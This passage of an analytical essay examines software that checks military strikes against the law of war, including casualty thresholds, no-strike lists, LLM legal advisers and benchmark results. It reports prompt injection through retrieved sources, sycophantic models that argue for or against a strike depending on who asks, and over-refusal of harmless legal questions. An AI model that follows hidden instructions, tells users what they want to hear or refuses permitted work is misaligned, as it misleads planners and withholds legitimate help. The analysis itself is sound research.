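    if protected-sign score >= 0.30:             add "possible protected person or object"
    if expected deaths > approver's limit:       add "needs a higher approver"
    if newest image is over 24 hours old:        add "old image"
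    if any field is blank:                       add "missing data"

    if reasons is not empty:                     return FLAG with reasons
    return PASS
```

BLOCK stops the proposal until someone with authority changes the order or the list. FLAG sends it to a lawyer. A strike marked PASS met none of the conditions above, but it may still be unlawful. The 03:40 warehouse entry, with a few invented details, might look like this.

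| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Location | Inside the permitted area, 400 metres from the nearest listed site |
| Label | Ammunition store, confidence 0.87 |
| Protected-sign score | 0.04 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 2 |
| Approver's limit | 5 |
| Newest image | 50 hours old |

The location clears both blocks, the sign score is low and the two expected deaths are within the limit, but the image is too old, so the program returns FLAG. An officer sends a drone, which photographs the roof at 03:46. The program runs again and returns PASS. Nobody has learned anything about what is in the building, because the rule checks the image's age and doesn't require anyone to look at it. A better rule would require an analyst to record what the new image shows.

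The code does not use the 0.87. A programmer could easily add a line that passes anything above 0.85, which would set a legal standard that no lawyer chose. As Klonowska notes in the Asser Institute's *Interview Klaudia Klonowska*, confidence may mean near-certainty to an international lawyer, but a model's confidence score is only a statistical estimate.

### Lists, boundaries and coded orders

The simplest checks compare a strike with a list of protected sites, a boundary on a map or a machine-readable order. They show only whether someone has already identified the place as protected and whether the commander's orders allow this kind of attack there. They need accurate coordinates and the current version of the list and the orders.

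These checks are valuable because people forget to make them. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list. General John Campbell, who then commanded US forces in the country, said the crew had sent the coordinates to its headquarters about a minute before firing. The staff there had access to the list but did not notice the match, which a program would have found in well under a second.

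A list fails when a site is missing or its entry is too crude. Suppose it stores a hospital as a single point at the main gate, and the checker blocks strikes within 200 metres of that point. A strike on a ward 280 metres away, at the far end of the grounds, would pass. Storing the outline of the site fixes this, but someone has to draw it and redraw it when the hospital expands.

Rules of engagement take more work because they contain exceptions. Programmers can write them in deontic logic, a formal language with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. A simplified rule on hospitals might say:

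FORBIDDEN attack(x) if hospital(x), unless lost_protection(x) and warned(x) and deadline_passed(x)

Software can apply this once each condition is marked true or false. The last two are facts a log can supply. But "lost protection" is a legal conclusion about how the enemy is using the building, so a person has to reach it before the program runs.

Work on civilian law has run into the same limit. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that researchers expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, and that the French tax administration has coded parts of its tax law. Most such projects are still pilots, and they concentrate on prescriptive rules such as who qualifies for a benefit. A minimum distance from houses is a prescriptive rule, but standards such as "feasible" and "excessive" are not. Coded orders also need effective dates and times,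 so that if the rules of engagement change at 03:00, the checker applies the new version at 03:40 and records which version it used.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the best-known early checker, the "ethical governor", in research for the US Army that he expanded into the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The governor sits between an armed robot's planning software and its weapons. It converts sensor data into logical statements and tests them against the coded prohibitions. The robot may fire only if doing so would break no prohibition and at least one order requires it to use force. The governor then searches for the weapon and release position that would achieve the aim with the least harm to civilians, and withholds permission if every option would cause them too much harm.

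Arkin and colleagues ran the governor in simulation. In one scenario, modelled on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, a drone finds fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because cemeteries are off limits. The simulation specified that the people were fighters and the place was a cemetery, so it showed only that the logic works when the inputs are right. Arkin designed the governor for robots that fire on their own, but the same checks can run on a proposed attack that needs a person's approval.

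### Collateral damage estimates and casualty thresholds

Collateral damage estimation predicts how many civilians a strike will harm, which is one side of the proportionality comparison. Planners can also repeat the estimate for different bombs and times of day to choose a less harmful means of attack. The American method, which the Joint Chiefs set out in a 2012 instruction, has five levels. Planners first check whether any civilian building lies within a set distance of the target. If one does, they adjust the weapon, the fuse and the direction of attack. They estimate casualties only at the fifth level.

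The casualty estimate is arithmetic of roughly this kind:

expected deaths = floor area in the danger zone × people per square metre × share of them who would die

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference table gives 0.002 people per square metre for a warehouse at night and 0.03 for housing. For a strike that kills everyone in a building of 1,000 square metres, the estimate would be two deaths if the building is classed as a warehouse and 30 if it is classed as housing. The building type therefore affects the estimate far more than the rest of the calculation does. If 30 people who have fled the fighting are sleeping in the warehouse, the estimate is still two. The American instruction also warns that planners cannot reliably predict secondary explosions, which is a problem when the target is an ammunition store.

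A casualty threshold turns the estimate into a decision. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the best-known type, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. If the expected deaths fall below it, a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. The United States has used such values, as have allies in coalition operations such as the campaign against Islamic State. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist, told CBS in 2007 that the value at the start of the Iraq war was 30, and that a strike expected to reach it needed approval from the president or the defense secretary. An Israeli officer whom Abraham interviewed put the limit in Gaza at 20 for a strike on anyone who had recently worn a Hamas uniform.

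The threshold determines who has to approve a strike, but not whether the strike is lawful, because the comparison leaves out military advantage. With a limit of five, a strike expected to kill four people to destroy one lorry passes, while one expected to kill six people to stop a missile launch goes to a general. The program also treats strikes separately, so three attacks on neighbouring buildings, each expected to kill four people, all pass although the expected total is 12. These are faults in the method itself, separate from any effect on how commanders think about proportionality.

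### Classifiers that look for signs of protection

Another kind of checker examines images for signs that a person or object is legally protected from attack, such as a red cross on a roof or raised hands. The software needs many labelled examples, including pictures of surrendering people taken from above, at night or through smoke, but few such pictures exist.

Athena AI, from an Australian company of the same name, is the clearest published example. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that detects signs of surrender, non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of injury, and alerts the operator that the person or object may not be attacked. The operator also sees the classifier's confidence and the likely blast damage, and engineers can trace each version of the model to its training data. A former military legal officer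 wrote scenarios of hard decisions made with limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the project reviews every six months.

Looking for reasons not to attack is sensible because a false alarm usually only delays an attack. A missed sign is more dangerous, since an operator used to alerts may take the absence of one as clearance to attack. Most civilians carry no sign, and a clinic in a private house may have no emblem. An enemy can also illegally paint a red cross on a command post, which would still trigger the alert. Roberson and colleagues describe plans for independent testing of how people perform with the system, but give no accuracy figures.

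### Language models that retrieve law and draft advice

A language model can take a question in ordinary words, so in principle it can address any legal question about a strike. Most designs add a search step. Siren Analytics' *Using AI to accelerate international humanitarian law research and analysis* describes a tool the company built with Les Surligneurs, a French group that checks legal claims. The tool searches a collection of legal texts, and a model adapted to legal language then drafts a first assessment for a lawyer. A military version would also need the rules of engagement and the facts of the strike, and the facts would have to come from a source other than a law library.

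Such a model may invent a rule, or apply a treaty to a state that has not joined it. A lawyer can catch either mistake by opening the cited text. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, is harder to catch. Stories of Purpose, a website about work in The Hague, reports that Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute has studied it in military AI assistants. The model may argue for a strike when a planner asks it to confirm that the strike is lawful, and against the same strike when a lawyer asks what is wrong with it. Asking both questions about every strike would at least show how much the answer depends on the wording.

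An enemy could exploit the search step. In a test of a public-sector assistant cited by Blycha and colleagues, a version that treated every source as authoritative was more easily misled by instructions hidden in those sources than one using ordinary retrieval. Adding an integrity check fixed the affected cases. A targeting assistant that reads intercepted messages and social media would face people who write such instructions on purpose.

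### One database behind several checks

These checkers all depend on facts that someone else recorded, often the same facts used to produce the proposal. Suppose a database gives the wrong building type for ten proposals. If four checks used separate sources and each independently caught half of the errors, on average fewer than one of the ten would get through all four (10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.6). If all four took the building type from that database, all ten would get through.

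The second case is realistic. When a database lists a school as a warehouse, the target nomination, the casualty estimate and the no-strike check all rely on that entry, and a language model asked for advice would apply the law correctly to a false description of the building. The Minab strike seems to have begun with an outdated entry of this kind, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026).

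At least one check therefore has to use evidence from outside the targeting database, such as a recent image that an analyst describes without seeing the label, a commercial map or a list of schools. If that evidence conflicts with the database's description of the building, the check would return FLAG. This would produce many false alarms, because commercial maps are often wrong too, but a false alarm would lead someone to look at the building, a step the other checks leave out.

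### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose the most elaborate current design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It is a general system for controlling AI agents (software that acts without a person approving each action), and only part of the proposal concerns defence. A force would first register each system to an identified person or organisation accountable for it. Lawyers and planners would then attach the orders that govern the system, such as the mission plan, and link paragraphs of those orders to lines of code. A component called the legal interlock would check each action against the orders before it took place.

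The interlock has four possible verdicts. "Allow" and "deny" correspond to pass and block, and "escalate" sends the question to a named person, as a flag does. "Forward" refers the decision to the server with authority over it, which matters when two allies' systems work together. A machine-learning component can make a verdict stricter but cannot turn a denial into permission. A faulty model could therefore delay a lawful strike or fail to raise an alarm, but it could not release a strike that the coded orders forbid. The commander could also require several officers' separate interlocks to agree for a chosen class of attack.

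The system would also regularly check whether the model in use is still the one that lawyers reviewed, so it could detect a supplier's unannounced update. It would record the version of each rule and a digital fingerprint of each input, so that investigators could run the decision again. It would refuse intelligence whose origin or fingerprint did not match the register. This would catch tampering but not outdated intelligence, because an unaltered entry that went out of date ten years ago would still match. The drafters of the orders would have to add an age limit for intelligence.

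A version of the architecture exists, but no results have been published. Blycha and colleagues write that a supercomputing facility is running simulations to compare the harm caused by agents with and without it. They have not reported how much delay the interlock adds to each action, and they accept that their claims to prevent certain failures still need a formal specification and a model of possible attacks. Their military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone that loses contact in the mountains and follows rules stored on a chip. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. The architecture suits a decision-support tool less well than a drone because the tool only makes recommendations, so the interlock could block little except the addition of a target to a list.

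The best evidence that fixed rules outside a model can control its output comes from public administration. Blycha and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who put a layer of such rules around four leading language models that gave public-sector advice in two Australian states. The layer restricted which sources the models could use, enforced citations and sent risky questions to a person. It improved every model's performance across about 12,600 scored answers. In an earlier study of ten models, a small model with such a layer was more accurate in its refusals than any of the large models without one. However, those assistants had official documents to cite, and such documents can't establish some of the facts that targeting depends on, such as what is in a warehouse on a given night.

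Blycha and colleagues say that even with a finished version of their architecture, the commander and the legal officer would still judge distinction and proportionality, and the system would still need an Article 36 review.

### Requests that break the law of war

Several teams have tested what language models know about the law of war. For *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025), Mavi, Găitan and Coronado wrote 322 requests that violate the 161 rules in the ICRC's list of customary law. One asked how to disguise fighters as civilians, and another asked whether soldiers could flog prisoners as a deterrent. They gave each request once to each of eight models from late 2024 and early 2025. Three other language models voted on whether each answer was a refusal and whether it gave a reason, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

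They then repeated the test with a safety prompt, a standing instruction that listed conduct the law forbids and told the model to mention the law where relevant. The last two columns give the share of all 322 requests that the model refused with an explanation.

| Model | Refused | Refused and explained | Refused and explained, with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0% | 24.5% | 98.4% |
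| o3-mini | 99.1% | 7.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 56.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |

Mistral Large gave some answer to 36 of the unlawful requests. The safety prompt made every model explain more of its refusals, although o3-mini still mostly replied that it could not help. It is less clear whether the prompt also made the models refuse more often. The figures confirm an increase only for Mistral, which refused a larger share of requests with an explanation when given the prompt than it refused in total without it.

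A high refusal rate can also hide a fault, since a program that refused everything would score 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the perfect score, answered only 65.5% of the harmless requests, such as how troops can distinguish themselves clearly from civilians. With the safety prompt, it answered 94.4%. For a compliance checker, the answer rate on harmless requests may be the more useful result, because staff soon learn to ignore a tool that refuses a third of lawful questions.

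Mavi and colleagues chose simple, explicit requests and say that real misuse would be less obvious. One request asked for a program that would make a drone find hospitals and fire missiles at them. Some models objected but still wrote part of the code. Targeting staff are unlikely to ask for that. They would submit a strike on a warehouse, and if the building is really a hospital, nothing in the request would give a model a reason to refuse.

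### Newer models on harder cases

The WARBENCH tests, which Li and colleagues ran in January and February 2026, come closer to a real decision because the model has to recommend a course of action. When a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three large open models complied in between 76% and 82% of cases. The weakest of the small models complied in 31%, and in only 7.5% once compressed to a quarter of its original precision.

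Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites for 27% and attacks on civilians for 19%. The models mostly failed because they did not identify that a rule applied, and the models that named more of the relevant constraints also violated fewer of them. Giving the model a fixed checklist of rules would be a simple improvement, because it would not have to recall which ones are relevant.

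A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how well it complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro declined 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude complied more often when it answered. The three commercial models refused the scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet region. Because Li and colleagues had removed the names of countries and places, this pattern may mean that the models recognised some of the wars. If so, they may also have recalled what happened and what lawyers said about it, which would make the test easier than a new case. The researchers discarded scenarios that models could recite, but their stricter test for memorised text worked only on open models.

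The scoring also has a weakness. Three experts in military law turned each legal principle, including proportionality, into a checklist, and three of the language models being tested applied the checklists by majority vote. The scores therefore measure agreement with a checklist, as judged by models that were themselves under test. Companies have released stronger models since February, so the highest scores are probably out of date, but no published test on the law of war seems to cover the newer ones.

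In a multiple-choice test by Johns and colleagues, models likewise did better at identifying facts stated in a question, such as signs of hostile intent, than at applying proportionality under uncertainty. A few models refused legitimate questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". Johns and colleagues recommend that forces run a separate compliance checker on a model's output and send doubtful cases to a person. They suggest training small models on their test questions to serve as checkers, although those questions offer no practice with missing or false facts.

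Scores can be much lower when a test asks for open legal reasoning. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and professionals. The models had to work through each case in stages, ending with a proposed remedy. Overall scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.58 out of 1, and the lowest score on a single task was 0.025. The scenarios involve a different body of law, so the results are only indirect evidence about targeting, but the task is closer to a legal adviser's work than choosing among three answers is.

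### Trials by military lawyers

Military legal offices have published almost nothing about how well such tools work for them. *LegAId*, from a new University of Amsterdam research project on the subject, describes the uses its researchers expect. Commanders or operators could ask a chatbot for their state's legal position, have it assess a planned operation, or have it draft a report afterwards that includes legal conclusions. The US military already requires its officers to use GenAI.mil, a general-purpose service, and the Dutch forces have built their own model, DefGPT. The project's researchers worry about incomplete information and extreme time pressure, and they have reported no trials yet.

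The published American material is about office work. The Air Force JAG Corps' *Large Language Models* gives military lawyers guidance on client confidentiality and controlled information when they use approved models. G2Xchange's *SBIR Topic 12765* reproduces a request from an Air Force legal office in Washington for software to speed up its slow manual reviews of legal and judicial data. Using these tools for office work could free lawyers' time for targeting, but neither document provides evidence about targeting advice.

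In one anecdote from December 2025, soon after GenAI.mil opened, a user asked its chatbot about an American strike on a boat and a further attack that killed two survivors. According to Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI*, the chatbot called the order to kill the survivors "unambiguously illegal". The law protects shipwrecked people who are no longer fighting, so the answer was sound on the facts the user gave. Disputes over real strikes usually concern those facts, such as whether the survivors were still trying to fight, and a chatbot has only the user's account of them.

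A legal checker may already have been used in war. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system applies automated reasoning to the legal basis for strikes. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published the system's rules, its error rates, or what happens when its result differs from a lawyer's.

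### Testing the whole checker

Nearly all published tests give the model a set of facts and score its answer. Targeting staff, however, start with a doubtful record and have to decide whether to believe it, ask for more information or wait. When Li and colleagues removed or contradicted some of the facts in their scenarios, models made worse decisions. But the models could not seek more information, such as by sending a drone or telephoning an analyst, so the test could not score the best response to a doubtful record.

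A useful trial would run the complete checker, with its database and its users, on a mix of lawful and unlawful proposals, and report the share of unlawful proposals that pass and the share of lawful ones that are flagged. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals in a day are unlawful, and that the checker flags 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Lawyers receive 235 files (45 + 190), so ten advisers can spend about half an hour on each, instead of the seven minutes they would have if they reviewed all 1,000. Five unlawful proposals pass without a lawyer reading them.

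Both rates depend on how the testers choose the unlawful cases. If they take correct records and add obvious violations, such as a strike on a listed hospital, a checker with a good list will catch nearly all of them. The trial should also include schools that the database lists as warehouses, and homes where the residents have taken in other families. A checker that reads only the database would catch almost none of these.

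## Whether a checker can replace legal judgment

If a checker let through fewer unlawful strikes than the headquarters' own lawyers in a trial of this kind, someone would eventually suggest letting it approve strikes alone. The case for doing so has three premises: that programmers can specify the rules on attacks precisely enough for software to apply them, that software applies them faster and more consistently than tired people do, and that what matters legally is whether an attack is lawful, regardless of who or what determined that.

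No government seems to have openly proposed replacing legal judgment with a checker, and the best arguments for doing so come from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) expects such weapons eventually to comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers ever have. Shany (2025) notes in *Programmed to Obey* that other proponents also expect them to cause less harm to civilians. A checker should be an easier case than a weapon, since it only has to assess a proposal that people or other software have already prepared.

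### What programmers can specify

Some questions in a legal review can be answered from records, such as whether a building is on the no-strike list or whether the newest image is less than a day old. Anyone with the same records will give the same answer, and software will give it sooner. Other questions have a right answer that perhaps nobody in the headquarters knows, such as whether a particular warehouse holds ammunition tonight. Software can estimate the probability, and testers can compare some of those estimates with what investigators later find. Whether the expected harm is excessive is a matter of judgment, and two careful lawyers who knew all the facts might still disagree about it.

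To code the rules, a force has to replace their words with numbers. Vestner (2024) gives examples in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The Protocol requires an attacker to presume civilian status in case of doubt, and a force could define "doubt" as anything below 80% certainty. Vestner thinks the figure can't be lower than 50%, because below that there would be more uncertainty than certainty. A precaution might count as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and would put the force at a serious military disadvantage.

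Vestner offers these figures only as illustrations. If the probabilities are accurate, 20 of every 100 targets rated at exactly 80% will be civilian. At the 50% floor, half will be, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in favour of civilians. Software could apply either figure but could not determine which is lawful.

Vestner expects the law to change as a result, because states that use AI in targeting will have to spell out what they mean by vague terms, allies will share their definitions, and commanders will start to apply the same numbers when no AI is involved. Some states may resist, because vague rules leave them more freedom. The change would make these judgments easier to challenge, because critics could attack a published figure of 80%, whereas a commander who privately settles for 55% can call that reasonable without anyone knowing the figure. But a figure that engineers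 needed in order to finish a product could also become the accepted meaning of the treaty without any state having argued for it.

### Two strikes with six expected deaths

Suppose planners propose two strikes on the same evening, each expected to kill six civilians. One would destroy a truck carrying spare parts, delaying the enemy's repair of two damaged tanks by a day. The other would destroy the only vehicle an armoured brigade can use to bridge a river that night.

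| | Repair truck | Bridge-laying vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 6 | 6 |
| Military advantage | Two tanks return a day late | A brigade can't cross the river tonight |
| Result with a limit of 10 | Pass | Pass |
| Result with a limit of 5 | Goes to a general | Goes to a general |

Most lawyers would probably call the attack on the truck excessive and the attack on the bridge layer lawful. No casualty limit can distinguish the two, because a limit does not account for military advantage. The check becomes a problem when staff take a pass to mean that somebody has found the strike proportionate.

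A limit can also distort planners' judgment through anchoring, the tendency for a number seen early to pull later estimates towards it. If the limit is ten civilian deaths, six looks modest, and planners may not ask whether attacking the truck after dark would kill nobody. Article 57 requires them to ask this before they weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. The Pentagon had dropped casualty cutoff values from its doctrine by 2018, though they seem to have influenced its allies for longer.

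An obvious improvement is to include military advantage in the program. Vestner describes a 2022 computational model that weights civilian harm and elements of military advantage, such as ground gained and the safety of the attacker's own troops, and includes probabilities. In a much simplified version with invented numbers, the truck is worth 2 points and the bridge layer 56, after allowing for the chance that the bomb misses. The strike counts as excessive if the civilian deaths add up to more points than the target is worth.

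| Points per civilian death | Cost of six deaths | Truck (2 points) | Bridge layer (56 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | Excessive | Not excessive |
| 5 | 30 | Excessive | Not excessive |
| 10 | 60 | Excessive | Excessive |

The model works well for the truck because the answer is the same at any weight above a third of a point per death. For the bridge layer, the answer changes at about 9.3 points per death. Whoever entered the weight therefore decided the bridge layer case, possibly months before anyone found the vehicle and without knowing it existed.

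One lawyer whom Heller discusses proposes to avoid arbitrary points by measuring both sides in lives lost and saved. This might almost work for the bridge layer, but Heller doubts that it always can, and repeats another scholar's example of vital civilian infrastructure weighed against one tank and its crew of four. A count of deaths also leaves out the victims' ages, which may matter. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that the rule requires attackers to give harm to a child more weight than harm to an adult, and a field containing only the number six doesn't show whether any of the six are children.

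Engineers could instead train a model on past decisions and let it infer the weights. Some legal scholars think such a model is unfit for the purpose because it measures how closely a strike resembles earlier ones, while the law requires the commander to judge each strike in its own circumstances. They also argue that this judgment involves valuing human life and that a program cannot do so.

The point about resemblance seems right for unusual cases. If the six civilians are the engineers who keep a city's water running, few past strikes will help. The point is less convincing as a general objection, because lawyers also reason from earlier cases. But a lawyer can explain which earlier case matters and why, and a colleague can disagree. A model would also learn from decisions that nobody had shown to be correct, so if an army had been approving excessive strikes for years, the model would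 learn to approve them too.

### Whether people judge any better

The strongest reply is that human judgment is also poor. Heller argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Psychologists estimate that people make almost 95% of their decisions by fast, intuitive thinking, and the share is probably higher in combat. Heller imagines a new recruit who meets two teenagers playing with realistic toy guns. In principle the recruit can read the fear on their mother's face and understand that it's a game, but this recruit hasn't slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die. Heller concedes that machines will struggle to assess military advantage and excessiveness when judging proportionality, but sees no reason to think soldiers do it any better.

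*Unreliable Protection* (2020), by the philosopher Daniel Statman, the public policy scholar Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and others, reports an experiment in which 289 academics who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American members of the public judged how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in two military scenarios. Neither the academics nor the officers converged on an answer. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*.

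But the academics and officers, unlike the public, did respond properly to the facts that should matter. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, likewise found that relevant facts affected their judgments of proportionality. So experts seem to agree on whether a fact makes an attack more or less proportionate, but disagree on how much harm is too much. Nearly all of them would rank the bridge layer above the truck, but they would disagree about whether it is worth six lives.

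Those results partly support the case for software. Suppose four lawyers in a headquarters, if pressed, would value a civilian death at 3, 6, 9 and 12 points. The strike on the bridge layer would go ahead if any of the first three were on duty, but the fourth would object. Whether six people die should not depend on which lawyer is on duty. A program would give the same answer on every shift and in every headquarters.

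A checker that gives too little weight to civilian life would also affect every strike, and nobody's objection would draw attention to the error. A lawyer who undervalues civilian life affects only the files that lawyer reads, and colleagues may notice. The checker's consistency is useful only once there is reason to trust the weight it uses.

Heller has a better argument for making the decision earlier. People who program and activate a weapon work away from the fighting and have time to reason carefully, so Heller would have them certify in advance that the weapon can do its task lawfully, instead of having an operator supervise each attack. This is a good reason to write the coded rules in peacetime, with lawyers present. But it doesn't solve the problem of the bridge layer, whose value depends on where the brigade is that night.

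### Testing without agreed answers

If experts can't agree on the right answer, it's unclear what evidence would show that a checker does better than they do. Suppose ten experts each name the largest number of civilian deaths they would accept to destroy the bridge layer, and answer 0, 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50. Six of them would allow a strike expected to kill six civilians, and four would not. A checker would agree with 60% of the experts if it passed the strike and 40% if it blocked it. Neither percentage is an accuracy rate, though a supplier could easily present it as one.

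Testers can still use the ends of the range. Nine of these experts would accept one death from a strike, and none would accept 60, so if a checker blocked a strike with one death or approved one with 60, its makers would need to explain why. Doing well on these tests would show only that the checker can handle easy cases.

Some tests of a checker don't require agreement on the right answer. If a program blocks a strike at six expected civilian deaths and passes it at eight, with nothing else changed, it is wrong whatever "excessive" means. Its answer also shouldn't change with the civilians' nationality or the order in which an officer presents the same facts. A language model could well fail such tests, since its answers can depend on wording. Passing them shows that a program is consistent, not that its answers are correct, but human lawyers might not always pass them either.

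The factual parts of the judgment have right answers. If 100 strikes with an estimate of two deaths each kill 900 people, the estimates are far too low. A single strike that killed more people than estimated would prove little, because the law judges commanders on what they could expect at the time. A headquarters could also have its staff review the same files with and without the checker and compare how many misidentified building types they catch. Such results could show that software is better at estimating harm, but not whether it is better at deciding how much harm is too much.

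Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes from the disagreement that if nobody can name the right number, reviewers should examine the process before the attack and the military's investigation of civilian harm afterwards. A checker could help by recording whether staff looked for a less harmful option. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the same experiment, suggests seeing proportionality through virtue ethics, which is concerned with the character of the person deciding. If that is correct, a program can't make a proportionality judgment, because it has no character to assess.

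### Whether the law requires a person to decide

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Greipl treats Article 57's reference to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" as one of the few places where the treaties imply a human decision-maker. Greipl adds that lawyers tend to idealise this person as free of emotion and bias and in control of the technology, which suits companies that claim their software is more objective than people. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* also argues that the law requires human assessment, because the rules on attacks depend on the discretion of a reasonable commander. A person therefore has to make an assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, but where remains an open question.

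Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, rejects a requirement for human judgment and points out that states have not agreed that the law obliges people to select and engage targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who say autonomous weapons can't reliably tell civilians from fighters misread the principle of distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians and attacks that are indiscriminate by nature. On this reading, the law regulates what an attacker does and sets few rules for the reasoning behind it.

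The two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Heller sees no need for a human to control each attack, but he also insists that an autonomous weapon decides nothing, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. In his view, the people who chose the kinds of target have decided to kill. If so, a person always decides, and the dispute is over how long before the attack they may do so.

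A person can judge long in advance whether the harm from some attacks would be excessive. A commander can decide in March to attack any rocket launcher firing from empty desert, because there will be nothing left to weigh when the attack happens in June. The commander cannot do the same for a warehouse at the edge of a town, because the military advantage and who is nearby depend on the night. The better reading seems to be that software may do almost any part of the work, but a person has to judge whether the harm is excessive, either for the particular attack or for a class of attacks so uniform that the relevant facts won't differ.

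A state that replaced all its military lawyers with software would breach Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, because the "legal advisers" in that 1977 treaty are people. But the article requires them to be available only "when necessary", so a state could keep a few for hard questions, let software screen everything else, and argue with some justification that it had complied.

A finding that a strike is lawful is also not a reason to carry it out, because the law permits attacks on military objectives but doesn't require them. Heller notes that a soldier may spare an enemy the law allows them to kill, and calls this an ethical choice. If the checker's approval launches the weapon automatically, nobody has a chance to make that choice.

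### Responsibility when a checker is wrong

Suppose a checker passes a strike on a clinic that the database lists as a warehouse, an officer approves the strike because it passed, and eleven patients die. The state's position is fairly simple. Article 91 of the Protocol makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so it can't avoid responsibility by blaming the program.

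Finding a responsible individual is harder. War crimes of this kind generally require intent or knowledge, and the officer honestly believed the building was a warehouse. The engineer who wrote the rule had never heard of the clinic. *Warfare* (2026) presents the resulting argument about autonomous weapons: a machine has no guilty mind, so criminal law cannot deter it, and it may seem unfair to blame the original decision-maker for something the machine did unpredictably. The article describes the question as unsettled.

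Heller replies that the gap is much exaggerated, and that human soldiers and autonomous weapons hardly differ in this respect. That is a fair point about criminal law, since probably nobody would have gone to prison either if a lawyer had looked at the same database and made the same honest mistake.

Prison is only one way to hold people to account, though. Investigators can ask the lawyer why the building looked like a warehouse, and superiors can retrain or remove the lawyer. When a program makes the mistake, the likely response is a software update, and nobody in particular has to explain the eleven deaths. If a pass counts as legal advice, it may also give commanders the protection of having sought advice, and they can get a pass in a second with no effort.

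Blycha and colleagues note that states have affirmed the need for a responsible chain of human command over autonomous systems. *Command Responsibility* (2021) could help make this more specific, because it uses the rules on a commander's responsibility for subordinates as a model for defining "meaningful human control", which campaigners against autonomous weapons want to make a legal requirement. Applied to a checker, the model would make commanders answerable if they knew, or should have known, that it was passing unlawful strikes and did nothing. To keep them informed, a force would have to send them the error rates and every case that investigators trace to a wrong pass. The force could also name the official who approved each coded rule and threshold, and refuse to accept "the checker passed it" as a reason for a strike.

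### Blocking, advising and clearing

How much this matters depends on what the checker is allowed to do. A blocking checker can stop or flag a strike, but a lawyer still reviews every file, so passing the check has no effect. An advising checker gives the lawyer a verdict, which the lawyer may accept. A clearing checker lets the strikes it passes go ahead without a lawyer reviewing them.

Suppose again that 50 of a day's 1,000 proposals are unlawful. A lawyer working alone misses 10% of these, and a checker misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent and either can stop a strike, only the 2% that both miss (0.10 × 0.20) get through, which is one of the 50. But if the lawyer approves every file the checker passes, 20% get through. That is ten unlawful strikes, twice as many as the lawyer would have missed without the software.

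| Arrangement | Unlawful strikes missed | Out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer alone | 10% | 5 |
| Checker alone | 20% | 10 |
| Both, independent, either can stop a strike | 2% | 1 |
| The same, but a bad database entry fools both in 5% of cases | 5.8% | about 3 |
| Lawyer defers on half of the files the checker passes | 11% | 5 or 6 |
| Lawyer defers on all of them | 20% | 10 |
| Checker clears strikes, and lawyer reads only the flagged files | 28% | 14 |

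The rows on deference come from a short formula, in which d is the share of passed files on which the lawyer defers:

share missed = checker's miss rate × (d + (1 − d) × lawyer's miss rate)

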